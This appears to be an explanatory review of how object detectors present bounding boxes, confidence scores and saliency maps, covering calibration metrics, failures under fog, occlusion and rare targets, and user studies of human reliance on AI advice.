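# Confidence scores, bounding boxes and saliency maps: do they help people understand and rely rightly on object detectors?

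## What does an object detector show its operator, and what counts as understanding it?

An object detector is a program that finds objects of chosen kinds in an image and marks where each one is. Airports use detectors on X-ray images of luggage, hospitals on mammograms, armies on drone footage, and carmakers on images from a car's cameras. Developers make a detector by training a neural network on many images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. In many of these settings a person, the operator, still makes or approves the decision. The operator sees a rectangle around part of the image, often a number next to it, and in some systems a heat map over the image, but not the computation that produced them.

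Designers hope that such displays will help operators find more targets, foresee the detector's mistakes and rely on it only when it is right. A display can do one of these and fail at the others, so whether a study finds that it "works" depends heavily on what the study measured.

### From image to screen

Given an X-ray image of a suitcase that holds two kitchen knives and an umbrella, a detector typically starts with many more than three boxes. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes how most detector networks first produce a large number of candidate boxes, which later steps cut down to a few. Both designs the paper studies work this way: Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions likely to contain something and then classifies each region, and YOLO, which does the whole job with a single network.

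Petsiuk and colleagues write each candidate as a list of numbers, d = [L, O, P]. L holds the coordinates of two opposite corners of the box. O is the objectness, an estimate between 0 and 1 that the box contains an object of any kind (Faster R-CNN does not give this number). P is a list of probabilities, one for each class, such as "knife", "pistol" or "bottle". The software computes a single confidence score for the box from these numbers; YOLO-type detectors commonly multiply the objectness by the class probability. The score can be read as the chance that the detector is right only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match its actual rate of success.

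Several candidates usually crowd around the same object, and the software needs a measure of how far two boxes overlap. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If candidate A is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and candidate B is the same size but 20 pixels further right, they share 80 × 40 = 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,200 = 4,800. Their IoU is therefore 3,200 / 4,800, or about 0.67.

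Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, often 0.5, and repeats this with the best remaining box. Finally, the software hides any detection whose score is below a threshold. The example below shows the results for the suitcase, using invented scores and a threshold of 0.5.

| Candidate | What is really there | Score for "knife" | What the operator sees |
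|---|---|---|---|
| A | First knife | 0.91 | A box (a hit) |
| B | First knife again | 0.84 | Nothing, because B duplicates A |
| C | Umbrella rib | 0.58 | A box (a false alarm) |
| D | Second knife, edge-on | 0.41 | Nothing (a miss) |

The operator sees two boxes, one right and one wrong, and no sign of the second knife. The network did produce a candidate there, but an unmarked patch of screen looks the same whether the best candidate scored 0.41 or 0.01. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would bring the second knife back, but it would also put more boxes on umbrellas in other suitcases. Duplicate removal can hide a real target too. If the two knives lay almost on top of each other, their boxes might overlap by more than the limit, and the software would delete one as a copy. Some newer detectors learn to output one box per object and so skip duplicate removal, but they still need a threshold.

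Developers also use IoU to grade detectors. They often count a detection as correct if its IoU with the hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. Two boxes of equal size reach 0.5 when two-thirds of each box overlaps the other. An operator may therefore have to cope with boxes that cut off part of an object or include a fair amount of its surroundings, even when the detector's published accuracy is very good.

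### What the box, the score and the map convey

A bounding box gives a location, its label gives a class, and the score ranks the detection against others. These describe the detector's output but not how the detector produced it. An operator who sees "knife, 0.58" around an umbrella rib cannot tell whether the network responded to the thin straight edge, the handle next to it or something outside the box.

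A saliency map is meant to fill that gap. It is a heat map that estimates how much each part of the image influenced a given output. Petsiuk and colleagues make theirs by masking random parts of the image and recording how the detection changes. Their results suggest that the map adds information to the box, although they acknowledge that it might seem redundant because the box already marks the region that matters. For example, ski poles contributed to the detection of skis, and a tap outside the box contributed to the detection of a sink. Inside the box, the maker's logo influenced the detection of a laptop more than the rest of the laptop did, and a cat's face mattered more than its body. An operator who knew this might reasonably worry that the detector would miss skis without poles.

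An operator can check a bounding box by looking at the image to see whether there is a knife inside it. Looking at the image cannot confirm a saliency map, because the map is an estimate of which parts of the image influenced the model. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, Müller (2024) observes that saliency maps can show where an AI is attending but not what it does with the information it finds there. Even if the map is accurate, a bright patch on the umbrella rib shows the operator only that the rib mattered, not why the network took it for a blade.

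### Better work, better predictions, better reliance

When researchers report that a display helped, they may mean that operators did the job better, by finding more knives, opening fewer harmless bags or working faster. They may mean that operators could predict what the detector would do, for instance that it would miss a knife seen edge-on. Researchers test this kind of understanding with simulation tasks, in which people predict the model's output on a new image or after a change to an image. Or they may mean that operators relied on the detector appropriately, following it when it was right and overriding it when it was wrong.

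An operator can easily achieve one of these outcomes without the others. One who blindly follows a very accurate detector will do the job well without understanding its weaknesses. One who knows that the detector misses edge-on knives may still fail to find them, because they are hard for people to spot too. An operator can also reject a false alarm without understanding the detector, just by looking inside the box, but can't catch misses this way because a missed object has no box.

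Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making*, observed a split of this sort with an indoor navigation aid rather than an object detector. Thirty-two people wearing augmented-reality headsets had to choose the best of four targets on two floors, under time pressure, with suggestions from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They made some choices with a flat map and others with a view that drew the targets into the scene as if the walls were transparent. The see-through view helped them relate the information to the space around them, but it also led them to accept more of the wrong suggestions, which the researchers attributed partly to how real the display looked. The sample was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that a display that makes a scene easier to read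 may not help people rely on an AI appropriately.

Müller's review sorts experiments by what participants have to judge. In image-focused tasks, they judge the image, for example by identifying a bird species or deciding whether there is a tumour. In AI-focused tasks, they judge the AI, for example by predicting which class it will choose or deciding whether it is correct or depends on some artefact in the data. Of the 68 studies, 54% were AI-focused, 40% image-focused and 6% both. Most dealt with image classifiers, which assign a label to a whole picture, so they provide only indirect evidence about detectors. The distinction still matters because saliency maps brought benefits less often in image-focused tasks. The benefits in those tasks usually appeared when the AI was right, while the benefits in AI-focused tasks usually appeared when it was wrong.

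Baggage screeners and radiologists do image-focused work, while an engineer looking for faults in a detector before its release does AI-focused work. A heat map that helps the engineer may not help the screener, so a study of people doing AI-focused work is weak evidence about baggage screening.

### When following the detector is a mistake

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior, because a person can trust a system without ever checking it, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. Trust questionnaires therefore cannot show whether operators rely on a detector appropriately. To find that out, a researcher has to compare what the system got right with what the person did.

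| | Operator follows | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Appropriate reliance (correct adherence) | Under-reliance (detrimental overriding) |
| **AI wrong** | Over-reliance (detrimental adherence) | Appropriate reliance (corrective overriding) |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms in brackets for the same four cases. With a detector, "follows" has to include acting on the absence of a box. An operator who clears a suitcase because no box appeared on it has accepted the detector's output, and if there was a knife inside, that is over-reliance.

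The overall share of correct decisions can hide both over-reliance and under-reliance. If a detector gives the right yes-or-no answer on 80 of 100 suitcases, a screener who follows it every time also gets 80 right. A second screener who overrides 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 15 of the 80 right ones gets 65 + 15 = 80 right as well. The first screener has an over-reliance rate of 100%, while the second has an over-reliance rate of 25% and an under-reliance rate of about 19%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference, which would matter if the detector got worse, because the first screener would follow every additional error.

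Mishra and colleagues found that a display can make people follow an AI's advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Their 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that used photographs and written specifications. Some participants could see whether the AI's assessment from the photographs agreed with its assessment from the specifications. The researchers had arranged the examples so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed, which made agreement uninformative. Seeing agreement still made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, while seeing disagreement did not change their decisions. Pricing cars is very different from detecting objects, but showing a box with a high score could plausibly have a similar effect.

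*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreeing with an AI doesn't prove reliance, because the person might have reached the same answer alone. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only where someone started with the right answer, saw wrong advice and switched to it. Raees and Papangelis found some version of this two-step procedure in 20 of their 22 experiments. The procedure suits a laboratory better than a checkpoint, where the screener has no first answer to record if the box appears together with the image. Researchers then have to compare screeners who see boxes with screeners who do not. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used novices, so their numbers may not apply to trained operators.

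The table depends on someone being able to establish the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that nobody can do this for many real decisions. How much this matters for detectors depends on the job. A hand search settles whether a suitcase contained a knife, but correctly marking a rifle in a drone image doesn't establish whether the man carrying it poses a threat.

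### Finding more, or just saying yes more often

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study people who search for faint or rare things, sorts decisions by whether a target was present. The hit rate is the share of images with a target in which the operator reports one, and the remainder are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of images without a target in which the operator reports one anyway. Neither rate means much alone, since a screener who stops every bag has a perfect hit rate. The sensitivity measure d′ ("d-prime") combines them:

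d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the operator cannot tell images with a target from images without one, and larger values mean the operator can tell them apart better. The formula assumes that the evidence for a target follows a bell curve with the same spread in both kinds of image.

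Suppose a screener working alone catches 80% of knives and stops 10% of harmless bags. Sensitivity is then d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. With bounding boxes on the screen, the same person catches 90% of knives but also stops 20% of harmless bags, so d′ is still 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. The boxes made the screener more willing to say "knife" but no better at telling bags with knives from harmless ones. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 10%, d′ would have risen to 2.56.

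Whether greater readiness is still worthwhile depends on how serious a miss would be and on prevalence, the share of images that contain a target. Prevalence is not part of the d′ calculation. If 10 bags in 10,000 hold a knife, the boxes in this example lead operators to find one more knife and open 999 more harmless bags.

The measure applies to judgments about whole images but is hard to apply to single boxes, because an image has no fixed number of places where the detector correctly drew no box. In experiments, operators therefore often give one yes-or-no answer per image. This can miss cases where an operator gives the right answer while looking at the wrong object.

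### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own looking and thinking. It can lead a screener to act on a wrong box, such as one marking an umbrella as a weapon, or to overlook a second knife because nothing on the screen marked it. Over-reliance is the behaviour, and automation bias is one possible cause of it. Agreeing once with a wrong output does not establish the bias, since the screener might have mistaken the umbrella's rib for a weapon without the detector. It is better evidence if people who see a wrong output do worse on the same images than people who see no output.

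*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

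## What does a detector's confidence score mean?

If a detector is calibrated, "knife, 0.9" next to a box means there is a 90% chance that the box holds a knife. An operator may naturally read the score this way even when the detector isn't calibrated, and detectors rarely are straight out of training. *Beyond Classification* (2023) measured popular designs on three image collections and concluded that modern detectors are intrinsically miscalibrated.

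### Where the number comes from

During training, a detector learns to give high scores to candidate regions that match a hand-drawn box and low scores to the rest. Almost all candidates are background, which can outnumber the others by about 1,000 to one, as Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) note in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*. The operator sees only the few boxes that remain after duplicate removal and thresholding, and scores that are accurate across all candidates may not be accurate for those boxes.

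Post-processing can reverse the direction of the error. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN's raw class probabilities were too low but became too high after post-processing. Duplicate removal probably contributes, because it keeps the highest of several noisy scores for the same object, and the highest tends to be an overestimate.

Detectors also differ in how they calculate the score. ATSS, a single-network detector, multiplies the class probability by an estimate of how well the box fits, while Faster R-CNN uses the class probability alone. A screener who changes machines therefore can't assume that 0.6 means the same thing on the new one.

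Developers can easily overlook all this because the usual measure of a detector's accuracy doesn't capture it. Average precision (AP) summarises how precision, the share of boxes that are correct, changes as the detector finds more of the objects. AP uses the scores only to rank the boxes. Halving every score would turn a 0.9 into a 0.45 but leave AP unchanged.

### Measuring the gap between scores and results

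For a calibrated detector,

P(detection is correct | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

To test this, researchers run the detector on labelled images, sort the detections into bins by score, and compare each bin's average score with its precision. They bin detections rather than whole images because one image can yield hundreds of detections, as *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) explains. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

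D-ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |s̄ⱼ − precisionⱼ|

Here nⱼ is the number of detections in bin j, n is the total number, and s̄ⱼ is the average score in the bin.

Suppose one bin holds 100 detections with an average score of 0.90, and 70 of them are correct. The gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, so the detector is overconfident in this bin. If it made 400 detections in all, this bin adds (100/400) × 0.20 = 0.05 to the D-ECE. An operator who trusted the scores would expect 10 false alarms among these 100 boxes but get 30.

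The average accuracy of boxes with the same score can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a detector gives 100 boxes a score of 0.9, and 48 of the 50 boxes on large objects are correct but only 22 of the 50 on small objects are. No single correction to the score suits both groups. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) therefore measures calibration by the position and size of the box as well as by its score.

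D-ECE also treats every correct box alike, whether it fits tightly or only just passes the overlap test. Oksuz and colleagues introduced the localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE), which compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes:

LaECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |s̄ⱼ − precisionⱼ × mean IoUⱼ|

They compute it separately for each class and average the results, so common classes do not dominate. If the 70 correct boxes in the example have an average IoU of 0.80, the score should have been 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, and the gap grows to 0.34.

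Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, removed the pass mark. Their version, LaECE₀, compares the score with the average IoU of all the boxes, including poor ones. In their example, two boxes on cars have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. The ideal scores are 1 and 0 under D-ECE with a pass mark of 0.5, and 0.74 and 0.48 under LaECE₀.

A "calibrated" score can therefore estimate either the chance that the box is correct, if it is calibrated for D-ECE, or how well the box fits, if it is calibrated for LaECE₀. Under LaECE₀, a score of 0.6 could come from an object that is certainly present but loosely boxed, or from a doubtful one that is tightly boxed. A screener deciding whether to open a bag mainly needs to know the chance that the box is correct.

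*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which deals with people in infrared drone images, argues that the IoU test for whether a detection is correct stops working for very small objects. Moving a box two pixels right and two down leaves an IoU of 0.88 for a box 60 pixels square, but only 0.29 for one 6 pixels square. A soldier could find the person with either box, yet the smaller one counts as an error and lowers the measured precision.

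### Judging a detector at its operating threshold

Calibration error covers only the boxes a detector draws, not the objects it misses. A detector that draws ten boxes, scores each at 0.9 and gets nine right is perfectly calibrated, even if the images held 100 objects and it missed 91. To show how misleading this can be, Oksuz and colleagues added useless one-pixel boxes, each with a score of zero, to a detector's output. These boxes were perfectly calibrated, so the measured calibration error fell while average precision (AP) stayed the same.

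Kuzucu and colleagues object that researchers commonly compute AP on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image but D-ECE on the boxes that score above 0.30. Neither set necessarily matches the boxes an operator would see. The choice of threshold can also change which detector has the best D-ECE. Of the five detectors they compared, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.30 and the best at 0.70.

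Both teams instead judge each detector at its own operating threshold, which they choose by minimising the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP):

LRP = (false alarms + misses + sum of location errors) / (false alarms + misses + hits)

The location error of a hit grows as its box fits less well. LRP is 0 for a perfect detector and 1, or 100%, for one that finds nothing. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Oksuz and colleagues found that LRP was lowest at a threshold of about 0.30 for ATSS and about 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, so a shared threshold of 0.5 would not have been best for either. At those thresholds, each detector drew about 6 boxes per image, compared with an average of 7.3 real objects.

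Judged this way, a strong detector seems to miss more objects than its scores might suggest. Co-DETR was among the most accurate detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues tested, and 89.9% of its boxes were correct, but it found only 77.3% of the objects.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer can leave the network alone and correct its scores with a function fitted to labelled images that it did not train on. One common choice, Platt scaling, uses two adjustable numbers, a and b:

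corrected score = σ(a × σ⁻¹(score) + b)

Here σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and σ⁻¹ is its inverse. With a = 1 and b = −1.35, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.70 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.21. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises, so it can correct errors that are more irregular.

These simple methods work well when the images used for fitting resemble those the detector will be used on. Across 14 detectors, Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression to reduce calibration error (LaECE₀) from 10.6–34.4% to 6.7–8.9%. It also outperformed training methods designed for calibration. On COCO, Deformable DETR had a D-ECE of 12.8%, compared with 8.7% for a version trained for calibration and 1.3% for the original with isotonic regression.

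Recalibration hardly changes accuracy, because it preserves the order of the scores within a class. In the suitcase described earlier, an umbrella rib scored 0.58 and a real knife 0.41. Recalibration could change both scores, but it could not rank the knife above the umbrella rib. Oksuz and colleagues reduced Faster R-CNN's LaECE from 43.3% to 17.7%, while its LRP stayed at 74.7%. Calibration alone also does not guarantee a given miss rate, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) points out.

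How well the correction works also depends on the data used to fit it. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted it on a different photograph collection, Deformable DETR's D-ECE on COCO rose to 14.2%, worse than with no correction.

### Fog, darkness and new cities

Weather can make detection worse with little effect on calibration. Kuzucu and colleagues tested Deformable DETR on street scenes from Cityscapes and on scenes with artificial fog.

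| Scores | Images | Calibration error (LaECE₀) | Detection error (LRP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clear | 20.3% | 57.2% |
| Original | Fog | 18.5% | 69.4% |
| Recalibrated | Clear | 9.0% | 56.8% |
| Recalibrated | Fog | 10.0% | 69.5% |

Recalibration still made the confidence scores more accurate in fog, but it did not reverse any of the rise of more than 12 points in detection error.

Oksuz and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Faster R-CNN on one set of driving images, recalibrated it, and tested it on images from different cities and cameras. Its LRP rose from 54.3% to 73.1%. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, draw attention to the kind of error behind this figure. Even with a lenient overlap test, the detector missed 58% of the objects, while only 13% of its boxes were wrong. An operator who checked only the boxes on the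 screen would have thought it fairly reliable.

When Oksuz and colleagues added artificial blur, noise and bad weather to the images, LRP rose again, to 83.0%, while LaECE fell from 9.5% to 7.2%. The system could reject the worst images, which may have helped lower LaECE, but a better calibration figure doesn't mean that a detector is performing well.

In other tests, the scores became less reliable. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that Faster R-CNN's calibration error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. Lightweight single-network detectors were more consistent. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, reports that scores can become too high or too low, that the error can vary by class, object size or part of the image, and that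 recalibration is difficult without labelled images from the new conditions. Telling operators to discount the scores in fog is therefore poor advice, since the scores may already be too low.

A fixed confidence threshold can also lead a detector to miss more objects when conditions change. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold for the YOLOv8x detector so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects on clear days. At night, with the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36%. Separate night thresholds restored the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far more than a person could check.

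They propose letting users state how many false alarms, λ, they would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being real, showing it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and hiding it costs the equivalent of λp. The software should therefore show the box when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9.1%. This rule requires calibrated probabilities, which the team estimated from the score and other outputs of the detector. On new images from the collection used for fitting, the estimates had a calibration error of only 0.11 percentage points. On images of real fog from another collection, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off were real, so the estimates there were too low by almost half.

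### When the target is hidden

The calibration tests above check whether a box marks some object of the named class. Operators often care about one particular object, such as a person they are following through a crowd. In *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, Yuanzhi He (2026) tested what happens to the score as such a target disappears from view. The main detector, Grounding DINO, searches for whatever kind of object the user names.

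The real-world test used 2,898 frames from 40 video clips. A frame counted as occluded if the target's visible area was less than 30% of its median for that clip. In the 138 occluded frames, the average confidence score fell to 0.53, from 0.73 when the target was fully visible. The detector still reported the target as present in 99% of the occluded frames, and in 94% of those the box was off the target.

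In three clips that contained another object of the same kind, the box missed the target in all 39 occluded frames. But in the other 99 occluded frames, from clips with only one such object, the box was on target just 8% of the time. The scoring rule may explain some of these misses. A box counted only if its IoU with the target was above 0.5, so a box drawn around the full outline of a mostly hidden object could fail. The 94% figure therefore probably overstates how often the detector marked something else entirely.

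In a more controlled simulation, the score responded to clutter around a visible target but not to the target being hidden. Between 3 and 12 grocery items stood in front of a target such as a soup can. The share of scenes in which the target was visible fell from 100% to 12%, yet the average score stayed at about 0.40. Under the heaviest occlusion, none of the confident boxes were on the target. When the items instead stood in a ring that left the target in view, the detector reported it in about 40% of scenes, down from 100%.

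Two other systems, OWLv2 and SAM 3, did give lower scores as the target disappeared, but their boxes also ended up on the wrong objects. These scenes were built to contain nearby objects that are easy to confuse with the target, so the rates will not apply directly to luggage or surveillance. Still, a high score for "person" may be correct even when the box is around someone other than the person the operator is following.

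### What an alarm is worth when targets are rare

Prevalence affects the meaning of an alarm even if the device and the images stay the same. The share of alarms that are right is

(prevalence × hit rate) / (prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate).

Suppose a device gives an alarm for 75% of bags that hold a target and 7% of bags that do not. The table shows what happens with 100,000 bags.

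| | 12% of bags hold a target | 1 bag in 1,000 holds a target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 9,000 | 75 |
| False alarms | 6,160 | 6,993 |
| Share of alarms that are right | About 60% | About 1% |
| Targets missed | 3,000 | 25 |
| Share of bags without an alarm that hold a target | 3.5% | 0.03% |

The device tells the bags apart equally well in both columns. An operator who learned in training that most alarms were right would be badly mistaken to expect the same at a checkpoint where targets were rare.

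The same arithmetic applies to calibrated scores. Suppose a score of 0.9 for a whole bag is correct when 12% of bags hold a target. The odds before seeing the image were 0.12/0.88, or about 0.136 to 1, and the score puts them at 9 to 1, so the image raised the odds by a factor of 66. If only one bag in 1,000 holds a target, the starting odds are 1 to 999, and multiplying by 66 gives a probability of about 6%. This assumes that dangerous and harmless bags look the same as they did in testing. A developer who knows the prevalence in use can make this correction, but an operator looking at "0.9" cannot tell whether anyone has.

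### Objects without a box

Some objects that get no box still have a score inside the system. In *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, Zhou and Jia (2026) reused the candidates that a Faster R-CNN detector normally discards. In 319 crowd photographs with 7,246 labelled people, the detector's ordinary output found 5,684. A second program that rescored the candidates found 6,004, a net gain of 320 even though it lost 110 people whom the ordinary output had found. More than 1,200 people still had no matching box.

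A system can also warn about an image as a whole. Oksuz and colleagues averaged the uncertainty (1 minus the score) of the three most confident detections in each image. This average separated images with familiar kinds of object from images without any, with an area under the curve of about 94% or more, where 50% is chance. Such a warning can alert an operator to a scene unlike the training images, but not to a second knife that the detector has overlooked in an ordinary suitcase.

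Detectors produce no usable candidate for some objects. Taylor and colleagues kept every box that scored at least 0.001, and 11% to 18% of the objects still went undetected. Lowering the threshold further could not give the operator a score for these objects, and the team writes that nothing at run time shows that an object was missed.

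## Do confidence displays help people decide when to rely on the system?

A detector cannot attach a score to an object it failed to find, so scores can only help operators judge the boxes on the screen. The argument for showing them is that an operator can accept high-scoring boxes quickly and take over on low-scoring ones, where the detector is more likely to be wrong. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, call this calibrating trust case by case. By contrast, a notice about the system's high overall accuracy might raise trust without helping anyone tell good advice from bad.

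The argument holds only if the scores are calibrated and the operator has information that the detector lacks. Suppose a calibrated detector draws 200 boxes, 100 with a score of 0.9 and 100 with a score of 0.6. A screener who accepts every box is right on 90 + 60 = 150 of them. If the screener instead accepts the high-scoring boxes, judges the other 100 independently and gets 80 of those right, the total rises to 170. But if the low-scoring boxes are hard for people too, and the screener gets only 55 of them right, the total is 145, which is worse than accepting everything. Inflated scores would also lead the screener to accept more false alarms than expected.

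### When people and the AI find the same cases hard

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested the argument on a non-visual task. They asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from a table of eight facts, such as age and occupation. In each of 40 trials, participants made their own prediction, received some information about an AI's prediction, and then chose which of the two to submit. Some saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people. The researchers chose the cases so that scores from 50% to 100% appeared equally often.

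When the AI's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw its confidence scores chose its answer more often than those who did not, and when it was below 60% they seemed to choose it less often. Participants without scores relied on the AI at about the same rate whatever its confidence. The pattern held even among people who had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction.

But their final answers were no more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI 75%. People did worse than the AI at every level of AI confidence because the cases that were hard for the AI were hard for them too. When they rejected a low-confidence answer, they usually replaced it with a guess that was no better. At high confidence, there was little room for improvement because people and the AI already agreed in most cases.

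The researchers also tried giving people an advantage by training a second AI without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and telling participants it had been left out. This made no significant difference to how much people relied on the AI, perhaps because leaving out marital status lowered the AI's accuracy by only one percentage point. Each of the eight groups had nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. In a follow-up, nine more people saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction, which improved neither their reliance nor their accuracy.

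A similar overlap is likely in baggage screening, where a knife seen edge-on may be hard for both the detector and the screener to recognize. But a screener who can have the bag opened gains information that the detector didn't have. A low score is then useful even if the screener is no better than the detector at reading the image, because it helps the screener decide which bags to search.

### When the scores are too high or too low

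Most people do not notice when confidence scores are wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, each with 126 people, on a visual task that did not involve finding objects. Participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence score, and answered again. The AI was a script that was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

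In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without learning which answers were right. The researchers then asked them about the AI's confidence before giving them 30 more photographs. Only 29% of those shown scores that were too low, and 26% of those shown scores that were too high, recognised the problem. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants before the practice whether the scores were too low, accurate or too high, and gave them feedback on each practice photograph. About three-quarters of those shown scores that were too low or too high then described them correctly.

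| | Scores too low (average 60%) | Accurate on average (70%) | Scores too high (average 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice adopted, no warning or feedback | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Advice adopted, with both | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy, no warning or feedback | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in accuracy, with both | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

An error of ten points in the average score made people lose about 40% of the benefit they could have had from the AI. Those who saw inflated scores followed more wrong advice, and those who saw scores that were too low rejected more correct advice.

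Warning people that the scores were too high did not restore the benefit. They adopted less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice, and their gain in accuracy hardly changed. Their trust in the AI's answers fell along with their trust in its scores, although the answers were as accurate as before. The warning's wording may have contributed to this, because its example of overconfidence was an AI with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, which is twice the real gap. A warning that gave the real gap might work better, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

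People in this experiment averaged about 65% without help, so a gain of 12 points would take them to roughly 77%, above the AI's 70%. They therefore had something to add to the AI's predictions, which may explain why accurate scores went with better results here but not in the income task. However, Li and colleagues had no group without scores, so they cannot show that accurate scores are better than no scores.

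*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect with logic puzzles, which drew on mathematical, verbal and spatial skills but didn't involve searching an image for a target. All 184 participants answered the same 20 puzzles, each before and after seeing a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, compared with about 26% for people in a pilot study. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence label was calibrated and by 2 points where it was miscalibrated.

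These figures depend on an unusual definition of calibration. The researchers counted a case as calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated in the reverse cases. Under the usual definition, a calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it scores at 90%, but each of those errors would count as miscalibrated here. The experiment therefore compared labels that always pointed towards the better choice with labels that always pointed away from it. Recalibrating a real detector could not produce such a clear contrast. The two sets of puzzles were also different, and everyone saw them in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

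The experiment is better evidence of how strongly people respond to the label itself. Participants who started with the right answer were more likely to switch to a wrong one when the AI's confidence was high. Participants also often dismissed correct advice that came with low confidence. They rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice, at 2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale. Calibration made little difference to the ratings (2.21 against 2.09). A manufacturer that chose between displays by customer satisfaction could therefore end up with the one that showed the highest confidence scores.

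In an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), cited by Fregosi and colleagues, an AI that appeared more confident than it should have been sometimes improved people's accuracy. This can happen if people otherwise give good advice too little weight. But inflating a detector's scores is risky, because it would also make wrong boxes more persuasive.

### Confidence scores for breast ultrasound

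Professionals may respond differently from the online volunteers in most of these experiments. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified five sets of ten images, the first without help. They saw only the AI's diagnosis for the second set, and the third added a probability for each diagnosis. The fourth also highlighted the suspected tumour, and the fifth marked areas of high and low confidence within the highlighted region. The AI was 81% accurate overall.

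The researchers called a score low if the AI's top probability was below 90%. Clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide when its diagnosis came with a low score than when it came with no score. Designers hope for this caution, but it did not measurably improve diagnosis.

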